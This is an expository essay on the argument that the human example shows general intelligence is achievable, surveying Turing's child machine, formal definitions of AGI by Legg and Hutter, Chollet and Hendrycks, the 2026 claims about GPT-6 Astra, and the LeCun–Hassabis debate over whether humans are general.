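# Whether human cognition shows that general intelligence is achievable

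## The argument from the human example and what it claims

The argument from the human example is that humans have general intelligence, so it can exist, and people should therefore be able to build a machine that has it. General intelligence here means the ability to do or learn a wide range of tasks, including tasks the system was not specifically made for. There are also competing, stricter definitions. A machine with general intelligence is called an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and researchers usually measure it against people.

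AI researchers still use the argument in about this form. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Safe Superintelligence, discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why people learn new skills from so much less data than AI models do. Sutskever thought there was probably a way to make machines learn as well as people do, because he saw the human ability as "a proof that it can be done".

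The term AGI is younger than the argument. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on how new technologies could upset the military balance, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence", but it did not catch on. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on machines with broad abilities, and Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" in reply to an email asking friends for something better. Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor, which psychologists use to summarise the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. The name also reflected a disagreement within the field. According to Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, mainstream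 AI had turned in the 1970s and 1980s to domain-specific problems, such as playing chess. The AGI researchers wanted to return to domain-general systems, which handle many kinds of task and had been modelled on people from the start.

### Four premises

The argument from the human example contains at least four claims, although it looks like a single step when stated briefly. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others.

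1. People have general intelligence.
2. A physical system produces it: the individual brain, together with what that brain learns.
3. A machine could do what this system does.
4. People could find out how to build such a machine.

Some AI researchers deny even the safest-sounding of these claims, that people are generally intelligent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has said that "human intelligence is nowhere near general". Roman Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the remark in *Human ≠ AGI* and argues that people have only "limited domain generality", meaning that they can learn a great deal, but only within a set of domains smaller than the set of everything learnable. If he is right, this mostly narrows the conclusion rather than overturning it. Wang notes that many people take AGI to mean a machine that can solve whatever people can solve, and humans have that range of ability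 by definition.

Other critics doubt that the ability belongs to individual brains. They argue that much of what people can do comes from culture, which preserves and improves technique over generations, and from institutions that split a problem among specialists. If so, an engineer who copied one brain would have copied only part of what produces the ability. The word "physical" in the same premise is less disputed now than it once was. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called the statistical evidence for telepathy overwhelming, and thought that if telepathy were real, the idea that bodies simply obey known physics would be among the first to be abandoned. Later research did not support that evidence.

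Whether a machine could do what a brain does depends partly on what machines can do at all, and Turing had already supplied the standard concept for describing that. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. A problem is computable if such a device can solve it given enough time and memory. A suitably designed Turing machine can also imitate any other if given a description of the other's rules, and digital computers can do the same up to the limits of their memory. *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May that year, uses this property to state the argument from the human example almost in full. It claims that a computer can replace any machine that takes in data and prints out results, though not a machine such as a bulldozer. If brains are "a sort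 of machine" of the first kind, it concludes, then a computer with the right program will behave like a brain.

Turing listed the assumptions that a critic could reasonably challenge. One is that calculation could, in principle, predict the brain's behaviour, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued quantum mechanics rules out. Another is that the computer has enough storage and speed, since a calculation that is possible in principle may need more storage or time than anyone could ever provide. Another objection is that a thing's existence doesn't show whether software can reproduce it.

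One of these worries was that nerves vary smoothly while digital computers move in discrete steps. Turing answered with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that also varied smoothly. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print, but when asked for the value of π, it could pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a probability of 0.55 for 3.14 and smaller ones for the rest. A questioner would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. This reply works for anyone who cares only about the sort of answers a system gives, but it does not show that a computer can match a brain's answers with a practical amount of computation.

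The remaining question is whether anyone can find a program that makes a computer behave like a brain. Turing compared the programmer of 1951 to someone on a desert island who wants to write a treatise about family life on Mars. The writer is short of paper, which stands for storage, but that is only a technical or financial problem. The bigger problem is not knowing what to write. Turing fully agreed with critics who said that computers might be programmable to behave like brains but that nobody yet knew how. He believed that someone would find the program, but presented this as an opinion. Many later writers have looked for firmer support in the fact that evolution produced brains, though how much support that fact provides is disputed.

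### What "achievable" can mean

The claim that general intelligence is achievable may mean only that no law of nature or mathematics forbids a machine from having it. A stronger claim is that people can build such a machine with the knowledge, money and time they are likely to have. A more specific claim is that they can build it by training on data, which is how developers make today's leading AI systems. They let an automatic procedure adjust millions or billions of numbers inside a program until its output fits a very large collection of examples, instead of writing out the rules for a task themselves. The most ambitious claim is that machines could have more general intelligence than people do.

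An example from Turing shows that strong evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. He thought it was probably possible to grow a complete person from a single skin cell. He wrote that this would be a superb feat of biological technique, but that nobody would regard it as constructing a thinking machine. If a laboratory managed it, the result would be very strong evidence that physical processes alone can produce general intelligence, and so that it is possible in principle. But the laboratory would have produced an ordinary person, which would not be evidence that greater intelligence is possible and would not help anyone write or train a program.

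The case that machines can surpass people therefore has to rest on facts about machines. Turing estimated in 1950 that the computer parts corresponding to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Patel noted that copies of a program could learn different jobs and then pool what they had learned, which human minds cannot do. "Humans are possible, digital computers are possible," Patel argued, and a combination of the two should be possible as well. Goertzel told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), that "the human level is an arbitrary point". These are good reasons to doubt that human ability is a ceiling, but greater ability is not the same as greater breadth. As Musser observes, pocket calculators are superhuman at a narrow task, and the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text)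 were general even though they were barely articulate.

The claim that training on data can produce general intelligence also needs separate support. When Sutskever called people a proof, he was comparing them with AI models that, in his words, "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example was evidence that some better way of learning exists, but not that the training methods of 2025 matched it or would do so with more data and computing power. He also cautioned that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could make them harder to match.

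Whether people can build AGI is now partly a question about existing machines. OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model, released on September 3, 2026. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expected human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years. Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Anyone who thinks that a machine already qualifies no longer needs the human example to show that people can build one. The example is still relevant to the narrower question of how much data a learner needs. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet,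 and people show that a learner can manage with far less.

### Why learning carries so much of the argument

The claim that people have general intelligence has to mean that a person can acquire a very wide range of skills, not that each person has every skill. A newborn can do little more than cry, suck and grasp, but thirty years later the same kind of brain may belong to a hunter, a surgeon or a mathematician. None of the three could do the others' work without years of preparation.

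Sutskever told Patel that "a human being is not an AGI". If AGI means a finished mind that can already do everything, people don't qualify, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning throughout life. Wang and Goertzel had included the same idea in their 2007 account of AGI. Wang reports that they meant a system with the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience", rather than one that can solve every problem.

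Because learning is central to the argument, much depends on what the learner starts with. A prior is knowledge or bias that a learner has before it begins a task. For example, an animal that expects objects to go on existing when they pass out of sight needs less experience to learn to hunt. Priors can be domain-specific, such as a readiness to recognise faces, or domain-general, such as a preference for simple explanations. If human ability rests mostly on many specific priors, engineers may have to reproduce much of what evolution provided, whereas if it rests mostly on one general way of learning, they may need only that method and enough experience for the system to learn from.

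Sutskever leans towards general learning because of how recent some human skills are. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, so human talent there may come from an excellent prior. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for that, yet people learn them well, which suggests to Sutskever that people have "just better machine learning, period". The inference is reasonable but incomplete, because a new skill can draw on old abilities for space, quantity or language.

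### Turing's child machine

Turing was the first to turn this picture of a learning brain into a detailed proposal for a machine. He made the proposal while discussing the imitation game, which he put in place of the question "Can machines think?" In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

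Turing thought that making a machine play the imitation game well was mainly a problem of programming. Guesses at the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, or roughly one gigabyte to a hundred terabytes. He favoured the low end and believed that most of the storage held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits to play the game, half the content of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce roughly 10^9 digits if they discarded nothing.

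Turing wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its initial state, its education, and its other experience, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, programmers could write the mechanism fairly easily, and teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

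Turing did not expect anyone to get the child program right at the first attempt, so he planned to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can think of a change to fix it instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

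Turing proposed teaching the machine through rewards and punishments. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it just did, and a reward signal makes it more likely. AI developers today use a descendant of this idea called reinforcement learning. Turing also saw its main weakness, which is that each reward or punishment gives the pupil at most one small piece of information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". The teacher therefore needs another channel, such as a symbolic language for giving the machine orders and facts. Turing managed to teach one simple child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

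His replies to objections mostly turn on the difference between building a learner and writing down what it will do:

- Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that a computing engine could do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing answered that a teacher is often "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside the pupil. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he compared the programmer to someone who plants a seed and gets a plant without understanding germination.
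- A machine without legs or eyes cannot go to school as a child does. Turing pointed to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and received an education all the same, because she and her teacher found a way to communicate in both directions.
- A machine's rules are supposed to fix its behaviour once and for all, so it seems that learning could not change them. Turing replied that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.
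- No list of rules covers everything a person should do, and some people concluded that a person cannot be a machine. Turing distinguished rules that a person consciously follows from laws of nature that govern a body. The lack of a complete set of rules is no evidence that there are no such laws, and they can be very hard to detect from outside: he had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would do next.

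Turing did not claim to have proved his case. He wrote that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and that the only satisfactory support would come from running the experiment at the end of the century. Machines that could hold a fluent typed conversation on almost any subject arrived about two decades after that, with large language models, which were trained on vastly more text than any child hears or reads. Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a new notebook was a guess, made without any experiments on infants, and his estimate of how much teaching the machine would need depended on it. His plan to build a childlike machine and then teach it has held up better. Sutskever told Patel that a safe superintelligence might start out like a brilliant fifteen-year-old, eager but knowing very little, whom its makers then send out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

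## How generality is defined and measured

The phrase "do or learn a wide range of tasks" leaves open whether a system must already have the skills or only be able to learn them, and which tasks make up the range. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort existing definitions of AGI by these two questions. They distinguish four ranges: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, and anything important that people can do. In practice, "important" has mostly meant work that earns money.

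People can learn far more skills than they already have, so an eighteen-year-old school leaver counts as very general if generality is defined by the ability to learn, but not if it is defined by current skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues also test each definition in three ways. It must be feasible, meaning some system could meet it, at least in theory. It must be consistent, meaning a definition that claims generality has to describe something truly general. It must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. Every definition in their survey fails at least one test. Many fail on consistency because Goldfeder and colleagues regard people as specialists and so reject the human range as a standard of generality.

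One proposal would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they cannot do. The measure is how fast it learns new skills. The system never has to hold every skill at once, which is meant to address the worry about feasibility. The proposal predicts that specialists will do best, with one AI folding proteins and another folding laundry. It clearly treats generality as a matter of learning, but leaves the range of tasks nearly as vague as before. It does not say what makes a task useful, and nobody can measure average learning speed without first choosing the tasks to average over.

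### A score over every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns that definition into a formula. Its range is the widest of any of these definitions and includes every environment that a Turing machine could simulate. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. In one example, someone tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

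The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones on the principle of Occam's razor, that the simplest explanation fitting the data is the one to prefer. Someone who has to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

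To see how the weights work, suppose there are only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and two agents. One agent does better in some environments than in others, and the other does equally well in all three.

| Shortest program | Weight | Lopsided agent's score | Adds | Even agent's score | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
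| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.0063 | 0.5 | 0.0156 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Total | | | 0.119 | | 0.079 |

The lopsided agent scores higher overall, although it scores zero in the most complex environment. The even agent would have to score about 0.76 in all three environments to match it. Doing well in more environments raises the total, but simple environments count for much more than complex ones. A perfect score in the 10-bit environment would add less than 0.001. The full sum contains far more long programs than short ones, so complex environments together carry more weight than they do in this example, but it still takes 128 environments of 10 bits to weigh as much as one of 3 bits.

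This weighting gives a low score to an agent that specializes in a complicated task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, earns high rewards at chess and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of how much reward followed each action after each observation, and usually picks the best action. The learner ranks higher because it can exploit at least some of the structure in a great many environments.

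*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes a recurring complaint that environments should be weighted by difficulty instead of program length. Legg and Hutter replied that an enormously complex environment can still be easy, for instance if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does, and that they wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. This explains their choice, but it doesn't bring the measure closer to what people usually mean by broad competence, because a hospital ward or a court case would presumably need a very long program and so would get almost no weight.

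A more damaging objection is that K depends on the computer used to measure it. Any universal Turing machine can be used, and switching to another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But K is an exponent, so a difference of 7 bits changes a weight by a factor of 128. If another machine described the 10-bit environment in 3 bits and the 3-bit environment in 10, the lopsided agent's total would fall to 0.007 and the even agent would easily score higher. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that one can pick any single environment and find a machine for which that environment alone determines an agent's score, to any desired accuracy. Legg and Hutter had suggested using the machine with the fewest states, but sixteen years after their paper, *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still called the choice "highly nontrivial".

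No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate a real agent's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes the definition as purely theoretical and offers a version that researchers can run. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that any two learning methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. However, the theorem counts all problems equally, which Legg and Hutter's formula does not do. The formula can also be useful as a scale even if no real agent reaches the highest possible score, which belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run.

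### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of a single absolute scale of intelligence. He argued that people must first choose a range of tasks to measure it against, and that the human range is the only one they can currently assess. He also argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. A lookup table that stores enough situations from a video game, with a good response to each, can play that game very well and be useless at another. Developers can always increase a system's skill by adding built-in knowledge or training data.

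He therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how little built-in knowledge and experience a system needs to become good at new tasks. In the formula, a system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the chosen range of

ω × θ × Σ P(C) × GD / (P + E)

Here θ is the skill level that counts as solving the task, and ω is how much people value reaching it. The sum runs over every course of training C that gets the system to that level. P(C) is the probability of each course, so a system that succeeds only some of the time scores lower. The other three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

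- P, for priors, is the part of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task does not count.
- E, for experience, is the relevant information that training supplies and that is new to the system. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from ten steps and a slow learner needs a hundred, the other ninety count only against the slow one.
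- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the part still missing for someone who has the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if that program already works on the test.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long and two learners end up solving it every time. One starts with 20 of those bits, gets 30 from training and has to bridge a gap of 50. Its efficiency is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The other starts with 50 bits, gets 30 from training and has to bridge a gap of only 20, so its efficiency is 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.25. A test of skill would show no difference between them, but by Chollet's measure the learner that started with less is four times as intelligent on this task.

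The terms depend on shortest programs, so, like K, they can't be calculated exactly. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for research and designed a benchmark, ARC, that loosely follows it. ARC's puzzles assume only basic knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry. Goldfeder and colleagues say his definition is the closest to their own but call it inconsistent, because Chollet grants that human abilities are general only "in a limited sense". They are objecting more to his use of the word "general" than to his measure. Chollet says explicitly that general intelligence is a matter of degree within a range, and his formula works for any range the user picks.

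### Matching people's abilities, or their jobs

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this standard into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body.

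GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% in total. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but none for storing long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions could count as generally intelligent, however high its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to the plain average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would put GPT-5 at zero because its memory storage score is zero.

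One advantage of the ten domains is that psychologists settled on them before anyone wanted to test an AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a developer therefore cannot pass by excelling in a convenient subset. But it adds that the score reflects coverage of known domains and does not require a system to cope with conditions unlike those it trained on. Chollet most wanted to measure this ability to cope with novelty.

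Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rate how well a system performs separately from how broadly. In the summary by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, an "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a Virtuoso but narrow. The chatbots of about 2024 were general but only Emerging. The scale for breadth has only two levels, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of breadth, one of which is mastery of a majority of human task domains.

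OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues list this sentence twice in their table of failed definitions, once mistakenly crediting it to Morris and colleagues. They call it inconsistent in one entry, because paid work is only a subset of tasks, and unassessable in the other, because the list of jobs to check keeps growing. Both objections have some merit, though a sample of jobs can give a fair estimate without a complete list.

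*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to recognise AGI only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A narrow product could meet that definition if it were popular enough.

### One adult, humanity and GPT-6 Astra

The same subject can count as generally intelligent under one of these definitions but not another. Applying each definition to a single person, to humanity as a whole and to a leading AI system helps show the differences.

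| Definition | An average adult | Humanity as a whole | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Unknown score, no pass mark | Unknown score, no pass mark | Unknown score, no pass mark |
| Chollet | The reference point | Somewhat broader than one person | Efficient on one test, no overall score |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably under 100% | Outside the definition | Not among the models scored |
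| Morris and colleagues | "Emerging" at most skilled work | "Virtuoso" or higher | Uneven, and short of professionals on most freelance projects |
| OpenAI's charter | Fails | Already does the work | Fails so far |

Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain deals with input from human senses, and they wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might come close to the human total. Their formula doesn't specify what score would count as AGI, so that threshold must come from elsewhere. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses the Legg–Hutter score but defines AGI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines ASI, artificial superintelligence, as a system that beats large groups of human experts at virtually everything, which makes the gap between AGI and ASI about as wide as the gap between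 one adult and humanity.

Chollet thinks this gap is smaller. He accepts that people who pool their efforts over time, or use outside tools, can solve problems that none of them could solve unaided. But he calls the gain in generality "incremental" and thinks it still falls well short of universality.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition probably excludes many ordinary people. Their sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and plenty of adults would get both wrong. Morris and colleagues use an even higher standard for most purposes, because they compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Someone who has never studied nursing, welding or Portuguese performs at the unskilled level in all three. No individual meets OpenAI's definition, since nobody outperforms other people at most jobs.

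Whether people have general intelligence depends on the definition. An average adult qualifies if the definition is based on learning, or on the ordinary abilities that most adults share. If it requires expert performance across many fields, only humanity as a whole qualifies, and the human example is then evidence of what a civilisation can do and much weaker evidence of what one brain can do.

Astra's results are just as uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collected them a week after the launch. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate a computer. It scored 41.4% on a benchmark of workplace automation. On ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark to grow out of Chollet's work, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That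 is good evidence of efficient learning within the test. Chollet's formula would also mark Astra down for any relevant knowledge it brought from training, which the action count doesn't measure.

The most direct evidence on OpenAI's definition comes from the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its Claude Fable 5.2 model had reached 41.3% and Astra about 21%.

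So Astra fell short of the professional on roughly four projects in five, and even the best system fell short on more than half. The charter's standard of "most economically valuable work" is stricter than the index in one way, because it also covers jobs that can't be done remotely. But the index gives no credit for imperfect work that would still save a professional a lot of time. Scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months, so a judgment that AI fails the charter's standard may not hold for long.

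### The claims that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that at the same briefing Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and said the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

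Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Huang has a commercial interest in the matter. Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The AGI Society also found that neither executive had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

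The claim is hard to confirm or refute without a definition, and outside assessments used different ones. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepted the claim with the reservation in its title. It also criticised Marcus, who co-wrote the ten-domain definition, for answering Huang with a different standard, a list of ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would take success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Forrester thought several of the tasks were closer to tests of superintelligence. The complaint is fair to the extent that an average adult could not pass, because a test that people fail cannot show whether a machine has the generality people have.

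ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, was more careful about its results. Information Age quotes it as saying of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the magazine that the benchmark covers fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but not the rest of human intelligence, and that probably no single test could measure intelligence that is "general".

The AGI Society also raised the problem of which system deserves credit. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra was used only to formalise and verify it. Crediting Astra with the other model's work would be like crediting one adult with humanity's achievements.

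Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors had made a more careful case earlier in the year, in *Nature* (2026), that AI already has human-level intelligence, and their title describes the evidence as clear. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, dates the arrival of AGI to the first large language models. He argues that predicting the next word well takes much knowledge about the world, so the training produced systems that people could ask to do an open-ended range of tasks, including many that no one had trained them for. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to everything else. The models can also call on other programs where they are weak.

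Goldfeder and colleagues reply that language is not enough, citing the Coffee Test of Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. A machine passes if it can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee, which most adults can do easily. A defender can say that this tests a robot's hands as much as its intelligence. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories is harder to dismiss, at least for the models of 2025, because a system that can't retain what it learns lacks the lifelong learning on which the human example rests.

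Goertzel gave Musser a different objection to Astra. He had been using it and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. A system that could do everything one capable researcher can do would support the claim of human-level intelligence, so his doubt has to rest on the missing creativity.

### Whether to keep the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer researchers to stop aiming at AGI. They argue that the shared term creates an illusion of agreement about goals. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts and whether its results surprise people. This vagueness makes claims about AGI hard to refute and lets developers put off deciding what a system is for and who should have a say in it. They propose a larger number of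 specific goals, which people from more disciplines and communities would help to choose.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper that Hendrycks co-wrote, takes a similar view out of concern for security. It calls the term AGI "not very useful" because AI abilities improve unevenly and there is no clear finish line. It recommends watching for particular dangerous abilities instead, such as expert-level virology, advanced cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI research. Seven months later, Hendrycks and new co-authors published a definition of AGI that sets the threshold at a score of 100%.

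That definition is also a good reply to the critics. It is specific enough for others to dispute its weights, and applying it to GPT-5 revealed a weakness in long-term memory that a general impression might have missed. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider this kind of reply, using the levels of Morris and colleagues as their example, and admit they cannot rule out a definition that avoids the problems they describe. They doubt it would help much in public, where a careful definition cannot remove the hopes and fears people attach to the word. Brockman's remarks support this doubt, since OpenAI had published a definition and Brockman, its president, did not use it.

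## Whether the human range is general or only wide

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether people have general intelligence. LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's sense of being general is "simply an illusion". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder reported both remarks in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. In a 2026 paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues answer Hassabis and Musk by name.

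LeCun told an audience at Columbia University that he hated the term AGI but thought human-level machine intelligence was possible (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). The dispute is over whether such a machine's intelligence would be general. Yampolskiy quotes a passage in which Chollet describes two possibilities. If the human mind is one instance of a universal intelligence, AI research has a definite end point, and reverse-engineering the brain could be the shortest way there. If the mind is a broad but makeshift ability suited to human problems, a machine that copied it would suit those problems too but might be poor at others.

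### The case that people are specialists

LeCun's main example was chess. He said "we suck" at it because a good player has to follow a huge tree of possible moves, and people lack the speed and memory to do that. Goldfeder and colleagues apply this to Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever. Carlsen is good compared with other people, but writing a program that plays far better is no longer particularly difficult. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for machines, while chess is hard for people and easy for machines. They argue that people find walking easy because their ancestors' survival depended on it, not because it is simple.

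Hassabis replied that Carlsen has a finite memory and limited time for each move. He was amazed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Carlsen's weakness against computers shows a limit on how well people play chess, whereas generality concerns how many kinds of task they can take up, and a chess program can take up only one. Skill and generality are connected, because people can do fewer tasks "well" as the standard rises. If the standard is the best possible performance, they do almost nothing well, but the same is true of every other animal and most machines. The invention of chess and jet aircraft is better evidence of breadth, since natural selection can't have prepared anyone for aircraft design. However, these inventions came from many people working over centuries, so they may not show what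 a single brain can do.

LeCun also argues that people cannot notice what they are missing, because nobody can imagine a task beyond human comprehension. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling of being general, but not evidence that the human range is narrow. People have also discovered some of their own limits. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something animals do and people can't do well. People cannot hear most of the calls that bats use for it, but in 1938 the zoologist Donald Griffin detected them with an ultrasonic microphone. Chollet, again as Yampolskiy quotes him, says that people are effectively unable to handle four or more dimensions. Yet mathematicians regularly prove theorems about spaces with any number of dimensions, using algebra where their visual imagination fails.

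LeCun offers a more specific thought experiment. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them and attached a device that reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, and a learner with no expectations about which fibres belong together would do as well as before. LeCun is certain that a person would never learn to see as well, even if the operation were done in infancy, because the connections in the visual cortex are mostly local and suit an image whose neighbouring points arrive side by side.

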